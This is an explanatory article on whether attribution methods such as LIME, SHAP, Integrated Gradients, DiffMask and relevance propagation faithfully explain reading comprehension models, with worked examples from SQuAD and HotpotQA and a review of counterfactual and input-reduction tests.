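# Testing whether attribution methods faithfully explain the answers of reading comprehension models

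## What attribution and faithfulness mean for reading comprehension

In natural language processing, reading comprehension (RC) is the task of answering a question from a given passage. RC models are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a passage led to a particular answer. Attribution methods are a common response to this problem. They take a model and one input and score each part of the input, which may be a word, a pair of words or a sentence. People treat the highest scores, usually shown as coloured highlighting over the text, as an explanation of the answer.

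Two attribution methods often highlight different words for the same answer, so we need to test which highlights, if any, reflect what the model does. One way is to edit the passage or the question, run the model again, and check whether the attribution scores on the original input predicted the outcome.

### What goes in and what comes out

An RC model receives the question and the passage as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An extractive model returns a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a paragraph on meteorology and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is the single word "gravity". To reach it, a reader might find the phrase about precipitation falling under gravity and then work out that "under" refers to a cause, not a location.

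A typical neural span model gives every token two scores, one for starting the answer and one for ending it, and returns the span with the best combined score. A passage of 150 tokens contains 11,325 candidate spans. The answers "yes" and "no" seldom appear in the passage, so a span model that handles yes/no questions needs some extra output for them.

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time and can use words that are not in the passage, so it can answer a wider range of questions. *ELI5 Long Form Question Answering* points out that requiring answers to be copied from the text rules out most "how" and "why" questions. Written answers are also harder to explain, because each token has its own probability, which depends on the tokens before it. With either kind of model, an attribution method needs a single number to explain, such as the score of the chosen span or the probability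 of the whole written answer.

### The datasets

Researchers who test attribution on RC models have mostly used questions from public datasets. SQuAD, the source of the gravity example, has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a span.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer but for which it contains a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the passage also mentions. Models for this dataset also output a probability that the question has no answer, and abstain when that probability passes a threshold.

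*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the "distractor" version, the model gets those two paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. A bridge question requires identifying an intermediate entity. For example, to say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one must first identify him as Thom Yorke. A comparison question compares two entities, and some have yes-or-no answers, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" Crowdworkers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, called supporting facts.

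DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has 96,000 questions that require operations such as adding, counting or sorting the contents of a paragraph.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the input's features. In text the features are usually tokens, and token attribution gives each one an importance score. Each score depends on a comparison with some version of the input without that token, and methods differ in what they put in its place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. Most attribution methods compute this effect only under assumptions that few studies state. Different methods also produce different rankings.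 The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, regardless of what the model does. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the dangerous case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

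They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against human annotations, because annotators mark what a model *should* use. This objection applies to HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues offered its supporting facts partly as a way to test how explainable a system is, by comparing the sentences it outputs with the ones people marked. A good match shows that the system can find the sentences people consider relevant, but it may still have based its answer on something else.

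An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

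The remaining tests are run on the model itself, and they need assumptions too. Jacovi and Goldberg find three behind the existing tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third, which matters most for highlighting, is that some parts of the input count for more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Removal tests, which delete the highest-scoring words and measure the change in the output, rely on this third assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it without endorsing it, and it is very doubtful for RC, as the example of the two bands below shows.

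They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where it is wrong. They consider it more useful to know how faithful a method is on a particular task or region of the input space. In one of their examples, a method might be faithful for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

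### What readers take a highlight to claim

A highlight is only a set of marked words, so readers have to interpret how those words relate to the model's decision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list the claims that people might attach to a highlight and group the reasonable ones under two headings, summary and evidence. If the highlight is a summary, the marked words were selected before the decision and contain everything that informed it. If it is evidence, the model made its decision from the full text, and the marked words support that decision, possibly along with other words.

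The difference matters even for systems that looked faithful by design. In a select-predict model, one component selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the unselected words never reach the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one such model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier correctly predicted the model's output 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it, and a reader who studied the words would not suspect it. They therefore want an explanation to give a true causal account and also to convey its information in the way readers assume it does.

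In *Evaluating Explanations for Reading Comprehension with Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) built a test for RC around one natural assumption of this kind. The published version, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, says that someone who sees a highlighted word may assume that changing it might change the model's answer.

A counterfactual is an edited version of an input. It is *realistic* if it still reads as a natural passage and question, which excludes inputs with chunks deleted or meaningless strings inserted. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets someone predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Ye and colleagues combine the two ideas by computing attributions only on the original example and using them to predict whether realistic edits will change the model's answer. This test is narrower than faithfulness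 because it covers only the edits someone thought to try. But researchers can check the predictions by running the model, without asking anyone whether the highlighted text looks right.

### The two documentaries

Their paper opens with the example of a yes/no question from HotpotQA about whether two films are both documentaries. The context describes each film as a documentary, and the model correctly answers yes. According to their code release, *EvalQAExpl*, the model has two stages. A ranking model picks two paragraphs, and a second model answers from those. The attributions explain the answer of the second model, which is a version of RoBERTa, a transformer network pre-trained on large amounts of text.

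Two token attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and DiffMask, give high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description. A reader would naturally conclude that the model had looked up each film's genre and compared the genres.

Ye and colleagues then changed "documentary" to "romance" in one description, in the other, and in both, which gave three new inputs. An original input and its realistic counterfactuals are together called a neighbourhood. The right answer to all three new inputs is no, because at least one film is no longer a documentary, but the model answered yes every time. So the model did not reach its original yes by comparing the two genre words, and a reader who trusted the highlight would have predicted the model's answer wrongly all three times.

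Both methods may have calculated correctly. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline, typically a string of mask or padding tokens, so a high score for "documentary" reflects the difference between that word and a blank. The reader wants to know whether the model distinguishes "documentary" from "romance". If the model is sensitive to the first difference but not the second, the score is accurate for the comparison with the baseline, but the reader's inference from it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this gap between an explanation and its interpretation.

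The paper also tests its own pairwise attribution method, which scores each pair of tokens. This method gave most of the weight to pairs that included question words and little to any pair that included "documentary". The paper concedes that the resulting highlight looked much less plausible at first glance than the other two. But only this highlight would have led a reader to expect what the model did.

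This one example cannot rank the methods, since the authors picked it to motivate their own. But it is enough to show that a highlight can match human reasoning very closely while the model's answer does not depend on the highlighted facts in the way a reader would suppose. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that the edits describe an unlikely film, a romance about smoking. They argue that perfect counterfactuals are extremely hard to produce, and that these are realistic enough for a robust model to get them right. That seems fair, given that the edited text states the genre outright.

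### Why RC is harder to explain than sentiment

Much of the early work on token attribution dealt with classification tasks such as sentiment analysis, where a model labels a review as positive or negative. Sentiment analysis uses the same transformers as RC, but word scores suit it far better because a word like "disappointed" pushes a review towards the negative label in most contexts. Despite exceptions such as "not disappointed", readers can still learn a good deal from a list of the strongest words.

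In reading comprehension, a passage word has little importance apart from a question. For example, SQuAD pairs the same meteorology paragraph with three questions, whose answers are "gravity", "graupel" and "within a cloud". "Gravity" matters because it matches "What causes" in the question, and a score for "gravity" alone does not record that match.

The problem is worse for comparison questions, where the independence assumption fails outright. For example, Iron Maiden is from the UK and AC/DC is from Australia, so the answer to whether they are from the same country is no. Moving AC/DC to the UK in the passage, or Iron Maiden to Australia, would change the answer to yes if done alone. Making both changes would swap the bands' countries, so the answer would be no again.

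Suppose a model gets all four versions right, and its leaning is a number that is positive for yes and negative for no. If the original scores −1, each edit on its own must add more than 1 to change the answer to yes. If the contributions were independent, the two edits together would add more than 2, and the model would answer yes more firmly than after either edit alone. But it answers no, so no set of separate contributions for the two countries can describe a model that does this task correctly. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction, and the correct answer here depends on it.

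Pairwise attribution can at least represent such a quantity, since it scores pairs of tokens, but whether those scores are accurate has to be tested. The usual test of deleting words and observing the output is also awkward in reading comprehension, because Ye and colleagues observe that masking a fact in the question often leaves a question that makes no sense.

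## How token methods score single words

Ye and colleagues tested four token attribution methods on RC models: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DiffMask. All four score tokens in both the question and the passage. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DiffMask, compares several methods on the SQuAD question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage begins with the practice facility and hotel of the other team, the Panthers, and continues: "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott." The answer is "Stanford University", and the methods try to explain the model's score for that span. The question and passage total 38 words, each counted as one token in the arithmetic below.

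To compare methods by hand, Sarpong and Commey use a far smaller model that multiplies two inputs, F = x₁·x₂. In reading comprehension, x₁ can stand for a question word (1 if present, 0 if blank) and x₂ for the matching passage word, so F is 1 only when both words are present.

Their survey also shows that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients share a template. Write zᵢ = 1 if word i is present and zᵢ = 0 if it is absent. The explanation is then a simple sum:

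g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φ₀ is the output when every word is absent, and φᵢ is the score of word i. The methods differ in how they calculate the scores and in what they count as "absent". The template has no term for two words together, so each method has to divide the effect of any interaction among the scores of single words.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. For the Broncos question, LIME picks at random how many of the 38 words to keep, picks which ones, and masks the rest. It runs the model on what remains and records the score for "Stanford University". After many such runs it fits a linear model to the results, choosing the coefficients that minimise

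Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the RC model's score for the masked text and g(z) is the linear model's prediction of it. The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave the text closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked and full text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The fitted coefficient of each word is its score. To keep explanations readable, they allow only K words to have a coefficient other than zero.

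In LIME's text version, a feature is the presence of a word anywhere in the document. This would merge the "Broncos" in the question with the "Broncos" in the passage, so a reading comprehension version needs a separate feature for each position. The user also has to choose the number of samples, σ, K, and what replaces a masked word. ContextCite, a later method related to LIME, masks whole sentences instead of words.

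Each sample requires one model run. In 2016, 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes. For 38 words there are 2³⁸ possible masks, about 275 billion, so 5,000 samples cover roughly one in 55 million. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Running LIME again draws different masks and may rank the words differently.

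More samples would not fix a poor fit. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The product F is a small example. Its four possible masks give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A linear fit that weights all four equally gives each input a score of 0.5 and sets φ₀ to −0.25, so it predicts 0.75 for the full input, where F is 1, and −0.25 for the blank input, where F is 0. Coloured highlighting alone does not show how well the linear model fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the samples and reporting it to the user.

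### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's linear fit on masked inputs but replaced its weights. Their method, SHAP, takes its weights from the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In reading comprehension, the players are the words and the payoff is the model's score for its answer.

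Let v(S) be the score when only the words in the set S are visible. Start with a blank text and reveal the words one at a time in random order. When word i appears, the score changes by some amount. The Shapley value of word i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words that does not include i. |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the total number of words. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

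The inputs to the product F can be introduced in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds nothing, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ comes first, the amounts swap. Each input's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and the two scores add up to F.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form with three properties. First, the scores and φ₀ add up exactly to the model's output. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score does not fall. LIME's weights are not guaranteed to have all three properties, and its fit to F above differs from the full output by 0.25.

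They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. A mask that leaves k of the n words visible gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the blank text and the full text, so the fit has to be exact at both.

SHAP gives a mask that leaves one word visible as much weight as a mask that hides one word, whereas LIME gives most weight to masks that leave the text almost whole. For the Broncos example, all the masks with one visible word together carry about ten times the weight of all the masks with 19 visible words. This is awkward for RC because a single word cannot contain both a question and a passage. Even a mask that hides only a few words can reduce the question to "did the Broncos for the Super Bowl?" The model still returns a score for such an input, and the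 regression uses that score as evidence about the original. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that inputs so unlike the training data could distort Shapley-based scores.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n words. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and even this two-sentence passage has far more words than that. Users therefore sample masks, as with LIME, and have to choose how many to use.

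Shapley methods also need a definition of v(S) for when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the visible words, which is its average output over the texts that could fill the gaps. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent. Words in a text are not independent, since "Clara", for example, is a good guess after "Santa". Sarpong and Commey note that when features are correlated, filling gaps independently generally gives different Shapley values from filling them to suit the visible words. They want every study to state which version it computed.

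### Integrated Gradients

Unlike LIME and SHAP, gradient methods use the model's internals. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one number in that vector changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token, which takes much less computation than masking the tokens one at a time.

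A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method assigns x a score of zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. With x for the input, x′ for the blank input (the baseline) and F for the model's output, the score of input number i is

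IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the full text. Each token's embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and users commonly add the scores of these numbers to get one score for the token.

For the product F = x₁·x₂, the path runs from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), and x₁ and x₂ both equal α at each point. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is α. Integrating α from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, and multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of 0.5. The same steps give x₂ a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0). The scores always sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

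A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the right value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. With 20 steps, their formula gives each input of F a score of 0.525, for a total of 1.05, and with 300 steps the total is about 1.003. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of words. If the total is far from the value that completeness requires, the calculation needs more steps.

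The baseline makes a larger difference. Sarpong and Commey repeat the calculation for F with a baseline of (1, 0). Now only x₂ changes along the path, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. If x₁ is the question word and x₂ the passage word, this baseline blanks the passage but keeps the question. The passage word then gets all the credit for a match that needs both words. A highlight that leaves out the question may therefore result from the baseline rather than the model.

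It is also unclear what counts as a blank text. An all-black image is a real image, but Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero embedding they use for text is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit. De Cao and colleagues doubt this. They saw no clear pattern in the Integrated Gradients scores for the Broncos question, and they suspect that the zero baseline is the main cause.

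Even with a better baseline, the method would still use points between the baseline and the text. Halfway along the path, the vector for "Stanford" is a blend of "Stanford" and the blank, and it matches no real word. Ye and colleagues mention this as a recognised concern about using the method in language tasks. The model was trained only on the embeddings of actual tokens, but the gradients at these blends make up almost the whole sum.

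Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on F, but they can disagree on other functions, even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

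They also acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. For example, the model G = (x₁ + x₂)/2 averages its inputs and, like F, outputs 1 when both words are present. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give 0.5 to each word in both models. But blanking one word lowers F to 0 and G only to 0.5. Although the scores are correct by each method's definition, someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether blanking a word would lower the output to 0 or to 0.5.

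### DiffMask

DiffMask starts from the idea of erasure, that a word was unnecessary if the answer stays the same without it. The obvious way to apply this is to search for the smallest set of words that preserves the answer. That search takes a lot of computation, and De Cao and colleagues found a deeper problem, which they call hindsight bias. On the Broncos question, the search kept only "Stanford University" and dropped even the question. Given only those two words, a model will return them as the answer, but that does not show that it ignored the question when it had the full text.

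DiffMask instead trains a small classifier to predict which tokens the model can do without. The classifier reads the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, and decides whether to keep or mask each token. A separate classifier does this at every layer, and a token is masked at a given depth as soon as any classifier up to that point drops it. The procedure then replaces the embedding xᵢ of each masked token:

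x̂ᵢ = zᵢ·xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)·b

Here zᵢ is 0 for a masked token, and b is a replacement vector that DiffMask learns during training, so nobody has to pick a blank. The model runs again on the altered input. Training pushes the classifiers to

minimise the number of tokens with zᵢ ≠ 0, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

where y is the model's original distribution over answers, ŷ is its distribution after masking, and D measures how far apart they are. The user sets the tolerance m, which was 1 for SQuAD and 0.5 for sentiment.

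A yes/no decision has no useful gradient, so during training DiffMask draws zᵢ at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 and otherwise gives a number up to 1. The token's final score is the probability that zᵢ is not 0, which is the probability that the classifier keeps the token.

Because the classifiers train on the whole dataset and use only what the model has computed so far, they cannot tailor a mask to one answer after the fact. In a test on a sentiment model, De Cao and colleagues instead fitted the masks and the replacement vector to a single example. DiffMask then masked every hidden state at every layer, because it had learned a replacement vector that worked only for that example.

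Most of the computation goes into training, before the first explanation. For a BERT model with 24 layers, De Cao and colleagues trained on 86,706 SQuAD examples once per layer, about two million examples in total, each with an extra run on the masked input. After that, an explanation takes little more than one run of the model, but explaining a different reading comprehension model requires training again. Sarpong and Commey caution that a learned mask predictor is itself a model that someone has to validate.

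De Cao and colleagues tested their method, DiffMask, on a task where they could work out the correct attribution. A small network had to decide whether a string of digits contained more of one digit than another, for example more 8s than 1s. The network had to count both digits, so every 8 and every 1 should share the credit. Erasure kept only one 8. DiffMask's attribution to the network's hidden states matched the correct one almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both erasure and Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that DiffMask works on counting, but nobody has a correct attribution to compare with for a large model on SQuAD.

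On SQuAD, DiffMask's classifiers for the higher layers masked more than 95 per cent of tokens, and the model still gave its original answer more than 90 per cent of the time. For the Broncos question, DiffMask tended to keep the question, the word for practising in both passage sentences, and every place that could have been the answer. It dropped "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers. This is at least a more plausible account of how the model reads than "Stanford University" alone.

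DiffMask's weakness is that its scores do not distinguish degrees of importance. For the product F, masking either input would change the output from 1 to 0, so both must stay and get scores near 1. A token that the model barely needs and one that determines the answer can likewise both score near 1. Ye and colleagues saw DiffMask give many tokens high scores at once, and they blame this for its poor predictions on HotpotQA's yes/no questions, where it trailed the other three methods.

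### Relevance propagation and newer methods

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is another family of methods. It goes backward through the network once and divides the output score among the neurons layer by layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), its guiding principle is conservation, which means that the neurons' contributions in each layer add up to the output score. In a linear layer, a neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. If two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to a sum of 3, they get two thirds and one third of the sum's relevance.

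Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, does not fit this rule well because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds new rules for it. When the network multiplies two numbers, each gets half of the relevance, so F = x₁·x₂ again splits into 0.5 and 0.5. Another rule covers softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the rule lets a constant term absorb some of the relevance instead of assigning all of it to the inputs.

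AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes as much as 20 to 300 passes. Achtibat and colleagues left SHAP out of their language model tests because it required too much computation. They measured faithfulness on the language model LLaMA 2-7b by replacing the highest-scoring tokens first in one run and the lowest-scoring first in another, then measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A larger gap is better. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the next-best method, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79, and Integrated Gradients scored 4.05. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and Integrated Gradients scored 1.23.

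On SQuAD 2.0, Achtibat and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer. With AttnLRP, it did so for 96 per cent of questions on Mixtral 8x7b and 94 per cent on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 68 and 10 per cent with Integrated Gradients. They describe this as a test of plausibility and note that it assumes the model relies only on the answer's own words, which is not entirely accurate. This assumption makes the test a poor measure of faithfulness. An erasure search that returned "Stanford University" and discarded the question would get full marks, yet De Cao and colleagues cite that result as unfaithful.

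Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input, which makes the scores depend on implementation details. This objection is reasonable if the scores are meant to predict how an edit will change the answer, since both networks would respond identically to every edit. But two networks that work differently might need different explanations if the aim is to describe the computation inside them.

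Later work has mostly refined the relevance rules. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps only the relevance that passes through attention components with an identifiable syntactic or positional role. On classification and question answering datasets, it improved on eight other methods by 3 to 33 per cent on explanation metrics. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the graph of operations that deep learning software already records to compute gradients, so the method does not depend on one model architecture.

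*Revisiting LRP*, also from 2025, found that existing relevance methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that records each token's position. This breaks conservation and loses any relevance that belongs to position. Ye and colleagues ran into a similar limit in 2021. Their HotpotQA model often changed its answer when they changed only the order of the paragraphs. They suspected that the model had learned to expect the answer in certain places, such as the first paragraph, but none of the methods they tested could show this.

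## Early tests on question answering models, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups combined attribution scores with edits to the question or passage, mostly to find out what question answering systems ignored. The systems they tested date from 2017 to 2019 and have long been replaced, so the error rates below are of historical interest. Researchers still use the testing methods.

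### Editing questions according to the scores

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied Integrated Gradients to three trained networks that answered questions about images, Wikipedia tables and SQuAD passages, respectively. They used an empty question with the unchanged image, table or passage as the baseline, so the scores measure only the effect of the question. For images, they left out cases where the empty question already produced the same answer, because there was no change in the answer to explain.

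The image system answered 61.1 per cent of its test questions correctly. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, it correctly answered "very". Only a few words in the question had high attribution scores, among them "how" and "bricks". The answer was still "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

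To see how typical this was, the researchers listed the words that most often ranked highest and deleted all other words from every question. The system kept 44.3 per cent of its accuracy with no question at all and more than half with only the word "color", so much of the accuracy it kept did not depend on that word. The researchers also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated low-scoring noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet". Among the questions the system had answered correctly, 75.6 per cent got the same answer as before.

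These edits check the low scores. To check the high ones, Mudrakarta and colleagues built empty phrases, such as "in not a lot of words", from generic words that had scored highly, and attached them to the questions. They also tried control phrases, such as "answer this", made of low-scoring words.

| System and edit | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images: three phrases of high-scoring words | 61.1 | 19.0 |
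| Images: three control phrases | 61.1 | 46.9 |
| Tables: four phrases of high-scoring words | 33.5 | 3.3 |
| Tables: two control phrases | 33.5 | 27.1 |
| Tables: function words deleted | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Tables: rows reordered | 33.5 | 23.0 |

In the rows with several phrases, a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase. The controls are needed because any odd prefix lowers accuracy somewhat, and only the extra drop from high-scoring phrases is evidence for the attribution scores. The comparison for tables is uneven, with four high-scoring phrases against two controls, but the difference also holds for single phrases. When placed before the question, each high-scoring phrase reduced the table system's accuracy to between 15.6 and 23.5 per cent, while accuracy with each control stayed above 31 per cent.

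The result in the last row of the table came from examining individual attribution scores. The system for answering questions about tables turns each question into a short program, a sequence of operations such as "take the first row" or "take the maximum". For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the program took the first row, and the scores attributed this operation to the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. When rows were reordered, the system's accuracy fell to 23 per cent.

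For the passage system, Mudrakarta and colleagues edited the passage rather than the question. They added distractor sentences that Jia and Liang had devised in 2017 to mislead such systems, to see which ones worked. The distractors fooled the system in 508 of 1,000 cases that it had got right without them. Distractors that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question failed in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the rest.

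Scores computed on the original passage therefore gave some information about what an edit would do, though word overlap may explain some or all of this. A distractor that keeps every high-scoring word usually shares more words with the question, and such sentences may be more misleading regardless of the scores. The study does not report a split by plain word overlap, which would have been a useful control.

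Mudrakarta and colleagues also repaired distractors that had failed to fool the system. For a question about the Count of Melfi, the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but it fooled the system once they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". In three of the five repairs they print, they also moved the sentence to the front, so the change in position may partly explain why those repairs worked.

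The prefix attacks are good evidence that Integrated Gradients found words the systems depended on, but not that it finds such words better than other methods do. Mudrakarta and colleagues say they could have used many other methods and chose this one for its ease of use and mathematical properties. Words like "many" and "what" are common in questions, and a cruder method might well have picked them out too. An attack also needs only a few trigger words, so a method could give misleading scores on most questions and still supply enough of them for the attack to succeed.

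### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the lowest-scoring words one at a time and looked at what was left. They call this input reduction. The importance of a word xᵢ in a question x is the confidence the model loses without it:

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where y is the model's original answer and f is its probability. To save computation, they estimated this from the gradient. They deleted the word with the lowest importance, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the model returned exactly the same span. The passage stayed as it was. A wider search, which could also delete other low-scoring words at each step, found even shorter remainders.

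"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tested DrQA, a recurrent network from 2017, on SQuAD. On average, questions could be cut to 2.27 words before the model's answer changed, and its confidence fell only slightly. Sometimes its confidence rose, as when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did" and confidence in the correct answer went from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos", although it is the only word in the question that identifies which of the two teams is meant. The model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?" Its confidence dropped by about half only when "Where" was also removed.

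People struggled to answer the reduced questions. Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and showed the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The workers' answers scored 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones, measured by F1, which rates word overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100. Other workers compared each reduced question with a version cut to the same length at random. They preferred the reduced question 53.7 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

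Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being sure of its answers to real questions and never teaches it to be unsure about nonsense. As a remedy they trained the model further on both kinds of input, maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H( f(· | x̃) )

The left-hand sum runs over normal questions with their correct answers. The right-hand sum runs over reduced questions x̃, and H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. λ sets the balance between the two sums. After this training, questions shrank only to 4.97 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" People's F1 on the new reduced questions rose to 51.61. Training on randomly shortened questions brought no such improvement.

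Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubted that overconfidence explains why models keep their answers when questions are cut to a few words. If it did, pre-trained transformers should be less affected, because their confidence tends to match their accuracy more closely. But BERT and XLNet still gave the same answers when SQuAD questions were cut from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 and 2.65 respectively. In 85 per cent of cases, BERT was more confident on the shortened question than on the full one.

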